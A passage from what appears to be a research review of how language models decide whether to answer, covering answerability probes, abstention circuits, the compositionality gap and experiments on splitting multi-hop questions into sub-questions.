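Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The heads and blocks all add their output to a running total, so the margin is the sum of their contributions plus a small remainder. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues first picked the 72 to 87 candidates in each model whose contributions differed most between the two kinds of question. They gave each candidate a gate that could scale its output down to zero, and trained the gates to raise the margin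 on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. Nearly half of the gates moved in the direction of the pressure. The candidates whose gates consistently did not move with it form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all the heads and blocks in a model.

Nguyen and colleagues call a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. These names are somewhat misleading, because the gates respond to the difference between a part's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. A part that pushed hard towards declining on unanswerable questions and did nothing on answerable ones would therefore count as commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts unexpectedly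 made the models answer more often. Removing them also lowered the average AUROC by 0.17, so they evidently carry much of the information about which questions have an answer.

The running total more directly supports the claim that correction comes too late. Over the first 80% of the layers, contributions towards answering built up even on questions that the model rightly declined, but the total then fell sharply. On the unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the decision.

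Moderately strengthening the parts of the model that promote abstention reduced wrongly answered questions from 30% to 20% but raised wrongly declined ones from 32% to 42%. Making the model more cautious about everything would have roughly the same effect. Even when these parts were strengthened a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions, whereas a tenfold increase in the parts that promote committing to an answer almost eliminated refusals of answerable ones.

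Nguyen and colleagues made better use of the circuit by training a small neural network on the contributions of its parts to predict whether a question was answerable. This raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, from 69.2% with the model's own margin to 81.4%, and reduced wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit got 69.4%, so the improvement did not come from the extra training alone. The gain was smaller on two datasets the network had not seen, averaging 6.9 points. The models therefore contain more information about answerability than they use.

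But all the unanswerable items were designed so that nobody could answer them from what the model was given, either because no answer exists or because the text doesn't contain it. A question about a birthday the model never learned is different, because it is an ordinary question that has an answer. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study, and of their three main datasets, only KUQ tests models without documents.

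### Answerable questions that the model gets wrong

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compares the two cases directly. The questions come from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Wagner put up to 300 questions to each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and recorded two signals for each question. One was answer confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The other came from a probe that Wagner trained on hidden states to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For Gemma 2 2B, the average scores, in standardised units, were:

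| | Answer confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The answerability probe scores questions the model gets wrong almost the same as those it gets right. It detects questions that have no answer, but gives hardly any sign that the model does not know an answer that exists. Answer confidence does roughly the reverse. The other four models showed much the same pattern. To check whether the probe ignores wrong answers because its training put them in the same class as right ones, Wagner trained another probe without any wrongly answered questions. It still placed those questions much closer to the ones answered correctly than to the unanswerable ones.

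The answerability probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but much of that came from the wording of the questions. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each question, and no hidden states, reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise, the word classifier fell to 0.59 and trained probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. The remaining signal was still useful. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe flagged the question reduced these rates to 42% and 14%.

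Probes that predict whether the answer will be right are more relevant to closed-book errors. Wagner's correctness probes, which read the hidden state before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger models but only 0.59 and 0.64 in the two smallest. These figures are imprecise because the samples contained few right answers, but those for the larger models are similar to the 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK) on trivia. Even a high overall AUROC is compatible with the blind spot for associated errors. A probe that scored 0.9 on the 84% of errors that are unassociated and 0.6 on the other 16% would have an overall AUROC of about 0.85.

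Wrong answers given with high confidence may have a separate internal sign. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026), Patel, Chen and colleagues compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones on multiple-choice exam questions. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 255 features that were more active when the model was confidently wrong but not when it was merely unsure. Switching off 137 of these one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average, so the model seems to make little use of them. But when the division between confident and unsure answers was loosened, only 7.5% of the features stayed in this group, and most of the rest also tracked uncertainty.

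Features that track both uncertainty and error were better predictors. Using just three of them to predict whether an answer was right gave an AUROC of about 0.79. Keeping only the answers that these features marked as safe raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, but the model then answered only 53% of the questions.

### Knowledge, control or both?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". That fits their questions, because the right response was to decline and the models held information that would have helped them do so. It fits closed-book errors less well. A model that invents a birthday it never learned lacks the fact, which is a failure of knowledge. It also fails to decline, but that is a failure of control only if the model has a usable sign that the fact is missing.

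A model usually carries an internal sign that it does not know when the subject is obscure. Existing methods detect most errors on such subjects, and training can get a model to decline most of the questions it would get wrong. For familiar subjects the sign is often weak or misleading, because recognising the name encourages an answer and a wrong association looks much like a memory. Training a model to act on the sign more reliably would therefore not catch many of these errors. Hallucination comes both from lacking a clear sign and from failing to act on one, and failing to act probably accounts for more of it when the subject is obscure. This evidence comes mostly from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and correctness probes worked better in the larger ones, so the sign may be stronger in today's best models.

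Multi-hop questions complicate this further because they do not name the bridge entity, which is the subject of the second hop. A model may recognise every name in the question and still know nothing about that entity. Recognising the bridge entity can help only once the model has worked out what it is. Asking about each hop separately puts the name in front of the model before it has to answer the second.

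## How is a question split into sub-questions?

Asking about each hop separately requires a list of sub-questions, called a decomposition or a plan. In a plan for the tunnel question, the second sub-question has a blank for the answer to the first, because naming the Yamate Tunnel would give that answer away.

### From written plans to prompts

*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) gave plans a standard form. Each step is a short English phrase that performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing, and it can refer to earlier results as #1, #2 and so on. For example, the plan for finding how many states border Colorado is (1) Colorado, (2) the states that border #1, and (3) the number of #2. The BREAK dataset contains plans that crowd workers wrote for nearly 84,000 questions from ten datasets. The workers saw only the question and could use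 only its words, a short list of function words, and references to earlier steps, which kept outside facts out of the plans.

Two years later, researchers were using prompts alone to get language models to split questions. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists the easier problems inside a hard one. It then solves them in order, using the earlier questions and answers as context, and answers the original question last. For example, if Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa, the model works out how many Anna has before it adds up the total. Self-ask, which Ofir Press and others proposed the same year in the paper that introduced Bamboogle, has the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions within one response.

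*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) divides the work among several prompts. One of them, the decomposer, writes one sub-question at a time. A controlling program passes each sub-question to another prompt with its own examples, or to a tool such as a search engine, and returns the answer to the decomposer. For example, to find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the first sub-question is which company made it. After the answer "Mack Rides" comes back, the decomposer writes the next sub-question, which is what country that company is from. Each part can also be improved separately. GPT-3 was bad at picking out, say, the fourth letter of a word, so Khot and colleagues gave that task its own prompt, which numbered the letters first.

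These methods also differ in how much context the model has when it answers a sub-question. With self-ask, it has the original question and everything it has written so far, while with Decomposed Prompting it may have only the sub-question.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of splitting questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, answered 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets using all three methods. In chain of thought, it reasoned step by step before choosing an answer. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered sub-questions in a single response. In factored decomposition, it wrote the sub-questions, answered each in a fresh context that did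 not contain the original question, and then chose an answer given all the sub-answers.

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it is what leads the model to its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In a third test, they added misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

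| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy from misleading hints, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness. Its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought, but 2.1 points higher than when the model answered without any written reasoning. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9 points with separate contexts, 21 with chain of thought and 29 when the model split the question within one response. Separate contexts protect against such hints because the model does not see them when it answers a sub-question.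 A sub-question about when the band Paramore formed, for example, does not mention which answer the user favours.

When a model relies on its sub-answers, a wrong one is more likely to spoil the final answer. But this reliance also makes a decomposed answer worth comparing with a direct one, because a model that ignored its sub-answers would often just repeat its direct answer. The figures come from a single model, now long out of date, answering multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

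### One question in three forms

Madhwal and colleagues put the same question to a model in three forms. Their worked example asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city. The plan is a small program, in a format that they took from *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that can take dozens of documents to answer:

| Name | Type of answer | Sub-question |
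|---|---|---|
| answer_1 | list | Which countries were the EU's founding members? |
| answer_2 | list | What is the capital city of {answer_1}? |
| answer_3 | single item | Which city is the northernmost among {answer_2}? |

The curly brackets mark the blanks, so they also show which earlier answers a line depends on. The type specifies whether the model should return one item or several, so that the answer fits into the next line. In MoNaCo, people answer the factual steps and ordinary code does the counting and comparing, whereas here the model does everything, including comparing the cities.

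The next table shows what the model sees in each form, apart from general instructions, and a correct reply. Here, "founding members" means the six countries that formed the European Economic Community in 1957, and the capitals are their present ones.

| Form | Call | What the model sees | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | The original question | Germany |
| Assistive | 1 | All three lines of the program, after a few worked examples | The six countries; their six capitals; Berlin |
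| Incremental | 1 | Which countries were the EU's founding members? | Belgium; France; Germany; Italy; Luxembourg; Netherlands |
| Incremental | 2 | What is the capital city of Belgium; France; Germany; Italy; Luxembourg; Netherlands? | Brussels; Paris; Berlin; Rome; Luxembourg; Amsterdam |
| Incremental | 3 | Which city is the northernmost among Brussels; Paris; Berlin; Rome; Luxembourg; Amsterdam? | Berlin |
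| Incremental | 4 | The original question, with the three sub-questions and their answers | Germany |

In direct prompting, the model must do any splitting itself. In assistive prompting, the prompt contains the whole program, which shows from the start what the list of countries is for, and the model answers every line in one response. In incremental prompting, each sub-question is sent as a new query, without the original question or any other step. If the model leaves Germany out of its first reply, the third call can only produce Amsterdam, and nothing in that call would reveal the mistake. The fourth call does include the original question, but it tells the model to use only the chain of answers it has been given.

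The example plan has a small fault, because its last line returns a city when the question asks for a country. In the incremental form, the fourth call can turn "Berlin" into "Germany". The assistive form has no such step, so its final answer is "Berlin". A strict judge might count that as disagreeing with a direct answer of "Germany", even though the model knew every fact. Madhwal and colleagues state that a model which answers every sub-question correctly must arrive at the answer to the original question, and their example does not quite meet that standard.

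### Why the plan is fixed in advance

Madhwal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash draft all the plans. If a dataset came with reasoning steps, Gemini translated them into the program format. Otherwise, it wrote a plan from the question alone. The researchers then checked each plan by hand and gave all nine models the same plans.

Giving every model the same plan rules out one explanation when two answers differ. If the plan is right, the difference must come from recall or execution. For example, not knowing the capital of Luxembourg is a recall error, while knowing all six capitals but choosing Amsterdam as the northernmost instead of Berlin is an execution error. If each model wrote its own plan, a bad sub-question could also explain the difference. Weaker models tend to write worse plans, so comparing large and small models would then mix differences in planning with differences in knowledge.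 Decomposed Prompting has this problem too, because its later sub-questions depend on earlier answers.

Even with a perfect plan, the three forms differ in other ways. The assistive prompt includes worked examples and the direct prompt has none, so some of the difference between their answers may come from the examples. GPT-5.1 also doesn't let users set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, so it might give two different answers to the same prompt. The question may also have two readings. The European Union came into being under that name in 1993, with twelve members. If the model counts those as the founders, the northernmost capital is Copenhagen and the answer is Denmark. The model could take one reading when asked directly and the other when asked in steps, without getting any fact wrong.

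### Who writes the plan in practice?

Someone using a chatbot has no checked plan to give it. People write good plans, though not perfect ones. Wolfson and colleagues judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 BREAK plans to be correct. One faulty plan, for a question about private institutions founded after 1990, returned every institution that met either condition instead of only those that met both. Four experienced crowd workers wrote plans for the longer questions in MoNaCo, and Wolfson and colleagues had to correct 14% of the plans, mostly because of formatting errors or sub-questions that could not be answered from Wikipedia.

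Machines have become much better at splitting questions. The neural network that accompanied BREAK in 2020 got 54 of 100 sampled plans right. In one failure, it dropped the last word of "Where is the youngest teacher from?", which changed the question to where the teacher is. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested in 2023 usually split questions sensibly, but it sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original, then repeated it unchanged after getting no answer.

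Madhwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, as a planner. They inspected 120 of its plans, 20 from each dataset, and accepted 103 (85.8%). Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 91%. In an automatic comparison, Qwen's plans covered about 87% of the steps in the checked plans and were about 8% longer on average.

A small error in the plan can make the final answer wrong even when every sub-answer is right. If a planner drops the word "founding" from the first line of the European example, the model could correctly list all 27 current members and their capitals, pick Helsinki, and answer "Finland". If the model had answered "Germany" when asked directly, a rule that withholds answers whenever the direct and decomposed answers disagree would withhold a correct answer.

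A faulty plan can also hide an error. A planner that writes all its sub-questions in advance may fill in a bridge entity when it should leave a blank. *DeFT-RAG* (2026), which studies systems that look facts up in documents, warns that a wrong guess misleads every later step. If a model wrongly believes that some other tunnel is the second-longest and writes that tunnel's name into its plan, it may well give the same wrong date in both forms. The two answers would then agree, so the rule would not catch the error. DeFT-RAG avoids such guesses by writing each sub-question only after the previous one is answered, much as Decomposed Prompting does.

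Leaving out a step seems to do more harm than adding one. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of steps in machine-written plans with the number each question needed. Answers scored 0.41 for word overlap with the reference answer when the plan was one step short, and 0.69 when it was one step too long. But they scored only 0.48 when the plan was exactly the right length. This suggests that the groups contained different kinds of questions, so plan length probably does not explain the whole gap. In *PRoH* (2025), a system that searches a store of linked facts, planning caused 33% of the errors.

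Faulty plans would hurt the strongest models most, because most of their direct answers are right. With checked plans, the rule withheld 12 of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on Bamboogle and only 2 of its 104 right ones. If 14% of the plans had been faulty, as Qwen's were, and every faulty plan had changed the final answer, the rule would have withheld about 16 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and its precision would have fallen from 0.86 to about 0.44. This is a worst case, because some faulty plans still lead to the right answer and a stronger model would probably write better plans. Madhwal and colleagues used the checked plans in their main experiments, so the real loss is unknown.

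## Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Splitting a question adds nothing to what a model knows, so it can help only when the model could recall every fact it needs but fails to combine them. In experiments by Madhwal and colleagues, six weaker models gained about ten percentage points in accuracy when they received the sub-questions all at once. The three strongest models gained almost nothing and sometimes lost several points.

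### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and others named this failure the compositionality gap and measured it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They took the questions for which a model answered both sub-questions correctly and counted how many it still missed when asked the whole question:

compositionality gap = questions missed with every hop known ÷ all questions with every hop known

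The gap persisted even in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four two-step tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country where a park lies. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but the 405-billion chat version did no better than the 70-billion model. Reasoning before answering could matter more than size. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

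The gap is wider for longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions of two to four hops by whether a model knew each hop separately. Their counts imply that the gap for Llama 3 8B is 41% at two hops and 59% at both three and four. For GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, the figures are 56%, 73% and 81%.

### Two lookups in one pass

A model that answers the tunnel question immediately has to identify the Yamate Tunnel and then retrieve the date work on it began, in one pass through layers that run in a fixed order. If the model identifies the tunnel only in a late layer, the layers that could have retrieved the date have already run.

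*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes a 2024 test of this idea by Eden Biran and others. Biran's team copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the remaining layers a second chance to use it. This corrected the answers to up to 66% of the two-hop questions that a model had failed.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measured more precisely how early in its layers a model must identify an entity to recall a fact about it. The prompts described an entity instead of naming it, such as "the country of citizenship of" some person, and asked for a fact about it. At the end of the description, Shi replaced the model's hidden state with the one it has when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, making this swap in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from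 3–6% to 20–26%, but making it in late layers failed. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the earlier swap achieved most of the possible gain.

Even when a model identifies the bridge in time, its representation of the bridge can be too weak. On another set of questions, written as sentences for the models to complete, Qwen2.5 7B got 51% right when it worked out the bridge from its own facts and 68% when a clear representation of the bridge was placed in its middle layers. Two other models improved by 13 and 14 points.

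### Facts the model has only seen alone

Whether the later layers can look up the second fact seems to depend on how that fact appeared in training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. For one group of these people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of somebody's friend, while for the other group it contained only single facts.

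The models could recall up to 97% of the single facts about the second group but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions about them. For the first group, accuracy on new two-hop questions reached 76% with the best mix of training text, but the models still got only 1% of three-hop questions right. Training only on text that always spelled out the bridge entity left two-hop accuracy at 2%. The models needed training on statements that left the bridge out.

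Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on facts about made-up symbols, and also included some of those facts in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model was trained.

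The reason seems to be that the model's upper layers never learn to look up the fact needed for the second hop. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only turn the result into a word. The model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, but the second hop then required a lookup in the upper layers.

Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a similar small model without changing its design. They showed it each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder in front so that the fact sat where the second hop would be. This worked only if the training also included some two-hop examples and the facts in those examples appeared in the new format too.

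These are small models trained on artificial data, whereas ordinary text mentions many facts in many combinations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) comes closer to real use by teaching invented facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned, perhaps because the familiar fact had appeared in more contexts in their training data.

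### Answers without a visible bridge

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without doing two lookups in sequence. Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into words, layer by layer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. But the birth year of a film's director appeared with no sign of the director. The method may miss some of what a hidden state contains, but the model seems to have learned some links directly from film to year.

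Liu and colleagues found something similar in longer questions. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer could be read from its hidden states at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions, so one lookup followed by another is still a reasonably good account of how the model answers them.

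### Newer models do better without written steps

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested stronger models on questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

| | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
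| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro does not let users switch its reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Some answers may still have involved hidden reasoning.

The figures for Claude and Gemini also come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right. So part of the benefit of reasoning in writing may come from the extra computation, whatever the model writes.

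Combining facts can be hard even when the model does not need to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It then gave them three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining the two kinds of statement. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. By contrast, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated the problem.

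### What writing the bridge down can add

Once a model has written "Yamate Tunnel", the name is part of its input and passes through every layer, so the model can look up facts about the tunnel just as it would if the user had named it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built something like this into the network. Their models run the same layers twice, and the second pass receives the bridge entity as if it were a word in the input. After training on the answers alone, two of the three versions answered almost all two-hop questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example, while a standard model answered almost none. When the models were trained on every word, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

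A little algebra shows how much splitting can gain. Let K be the share of questions for which the model can recall every fact, and g its compositionality gap. Let L be the share it gets right when asked directly although it cannot recall some fact, by a lucky guess or a shortcut. Then

direct accuracy = K(1 − g) + L

Suppose that splitting lets the model combine all the facts it can recall, and that it gets every other question wrong. Its accuracy is then K, and the gain from splitting is

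K − [K(1 − g) + L] = Kg − L

A model with K = 0.50, g = 0.40 and L = 0.03 would get 33% of questions right directly and 50% with splitting, a gain of 17 points. If the gap g were only 0.05, the same model would gain nothing from splitting, because Kg (0.025) would be slightly smaller than L (0.03). In both cases, the model with splitting would miss half the questions because it lacks the facts.

### Nine models, 1,433 questions

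Madhwal and colleagues report accuracy separately for each of their six question sets. Weighting each set by its number of questions gives these overall figures, in per cent:

| | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | 42 | 43 |
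| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 72 | 68 |

The first six models are open. Giving them all the sub-questions at once raised their accuracy by 9 to 11 points, whether they had 7 billion parameters or 72 billion. The gain disappeared in the three closed models. Madhwal and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but the gain hardly varied with size among the open models.

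Results on single question sets vary much more:

| | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA | 25.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA | 21.7 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 32B on HotpotQA | 31.4 | 30.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Bamboogle | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
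| GPT-5.1 on FRAMES | 72.3 | 72.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

With questions split into sub-questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered 89 of 123 Bamboogle questions correctly, up from 56. It must have had most of the facts already, since the sub-questions contained none of the answers. GPT-5.1 answered only four more questions correctly on Bamboogle and one more out of 282 on MuSiQue, and differences that small could easily be chance.

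Weaker models did not gain everywhere. On HotpotQA, the two smaller models in the table gained about one point from the assistive form, Qwen3 32B lost a little, and both Qwen models did clearly worse with the incremental form. This is likely because many HotpotQA questions don't need both hops, so a model can often guess the answer from the wording, which makes L large and g small in the formula above. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 8B gained only 1.8 points, probably because it had learned so few of the facts it needed to combine.

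The open models' gains may also overstate the effect of sub-questions. With the direct prompt, models had to give a one-line answer without showing their reasoning, while with the assistive prompt they wrote down every intermediate answer. Letting the models reason in their own words might have produced much of the same gain. In the older comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, ordinary step-by-step reasoning was at least as accurate as either way of splitting the question.

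In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model two documents per question, often in different languages. The model did better when given the right sub-questions one at a time than when told to "think step-by-step". The benefit was largest on questions it had previously got wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly. This shows that good sub-questions can help a model combine information, but it does not test recall, because the documents contained the facts.

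### Why the strongest models gain so little

These models probably worked in steps already, which is part of the answer. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro do not let users turn reasoning off. A model told to keep reasoning out of its reply can still reason before replying. The direct replies averaged 199 tokens across the nine models, far more than a one-line answer needs, which also suggests that some models reasoned first. If so, their replies were "direct" only in the sense that nobody supplied the steps.

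This would explain why the gain disappears between the open and closed models instead of shrinking gradually with size. It also fits the much smaller compositionality gap that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in o4-mini. But the closed models differ from the open ones in many other ways. A clean test would run the same model with reasoning on and off and see whether the gain from splitting returns when reasoning is off.

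Models can also learn to combine information without having the question split for them. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer HotpotQA questions from supplied passages. Splitting the question helped when models had no training examples. But one model did better without splitting after training on between 100 and 250 examples, and another after between 250 and 1,000. With the full training data, Alpaca 7B got 59.9% right without splitting and 54.8% when it answered the sub-questions one by one.

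Madhwal and colleagues suggest a "ceiling effect", in which the strongest models have internalised the reasoning steps, so writing them out adds nothing. They did not test this hypothesis separately. A simpler explanation, that accuracy was already too high to rise much, could matter on Bamboogle and Mintaka, where GPT-5.1 got about 85% right. It cannot explain the result on MuSiQue, where the model missed 46% of the questions and still gained only 0.4 points.

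The formula shows how both can be true. If GPT-5.1 can recall every fact for 54% of the MuSiQue questions and almost always combines them, splitting can correct few of its answers. For most of the other 46%, the model would be unable to recall at least one fact.

None of this explains why the incremental form made the strongest models worse. GPT-5.1 scored 7.8 points lower on MuSiQue and 6.5 points lower on FRAMES than when it answered directly. The assistive form used the same plans and lost nothing on MuSiQue, so faulty plans are not the reason. A more likely reason is that sub-questions lose context when they are asked in isolation. For example, if an early answer is "Georgia", the next call might ask for the capital of Georgia without any details from the original question that showed whether it meant the country or the American state.

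Missing context is probably not the only cause. The incremental prompt also asked for answers of one to three words where possible, and the final call had to rely on the earlier answers even if they looked wrong. GPT-5.1's score fell most on the two sets with some of the longest chains and rose 2.4 points on Bamboogle, where every question has two hops. Lost context and accumulating errors would each produce that pattern.

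### How errors build up over hops

If a model recalls the fact needed for each of three independent hops 90% of the time, it recalls all three for about 73% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Splitting the question can bring accuracy closer to that figure by removing errors in combining the facts, but it can't raise the figure itself. Increasing recall to 95% per hop would raise it to about 86%.

In practice the hops are not independent. A model that can correctly name the builder of an obscure bridge was probably trained on more text about the subject, and is more likely to give the builder's correct date of birth. It would therefore answer the whole question correctly more often than the product of the per-hop accuracies implies.

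Models seem to lose further accuracy when they answer without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions corresponds to about 77% per hop. If accuracy per hop stayed the same, it would score 46% on three hops, but Greenblatt measured 34%. The comparison is rough because the longer questions also used somewhat different facts. Accuracy falls as hops are added even when the model can read the facts. When every document was in English, Meng and colleagues scored answers by word overlap with the reference and got 56 for two hops, 49 for three and 40 for four.

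Wei and colleagues examined 50 failures of a model that answered sub-questions in sequence. In 21, the reference answer or its wording was at fault. Errors carried over from earlier steps caused 20 of the other 29, and mistakes in the last step caused the remaining 9.

### When a wrong hop still gives a right answer

For some questions, a model can get an intermediate step wrong and still give the right answer. In the question about the northernmost capital among the EU's six founding members, a model that leaves out Italy, or any other one country except Germany, still arrives at Berlin.

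Different bridge entities can also lead to the same answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. A model that got her birth year wrong and used 1996, when the Games were in Atlanta, would still answer "the United States". A model could also reach that answer without using the year, because her name and the country often occur together in text. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

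Lenient grading also marks some wrong answers as correct. One FRAMES question requires working out how many more home runs Willie Mays hit than Jackie Robinson. The reference answer is 519 (660 − 141). The grader accepts answers within 5%, or about 26 home runs, so a model that wrongly recalled 120 for Robinson would answer 540 and pass.

Meng and colleagues measured how often something like this happens when a model is given the documents. When everything was in English, 12% of the model's correct two-hop answers came with at least one wrong sub-answer. Most often, it got the first sub-question wrong and the second right. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, 33% of its correct answers came with only the first sub-answer wrong.

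Splitting a question can turn these answers into errors. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. The model gave the right date, 5 August 1948, when asked directly, but when given the sub-questions it named the artist as Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave a birth date for Parkinson. The direct answer may have come from a shortcut, or the model may recall Elmore's name only sometimes.

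## Does splitting a question make a model's confidence better calibrated?

Sub-questions could improve calibration even when they don't make the answer more accurate. A model that is 90% confident in its direct answer might report less confidence after it has to name the bridge entity and can only guess. A limited search found no study that compares calibration with and without sub-questions on multi-hop questions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on step-by-step reasoning, and their results conflict.

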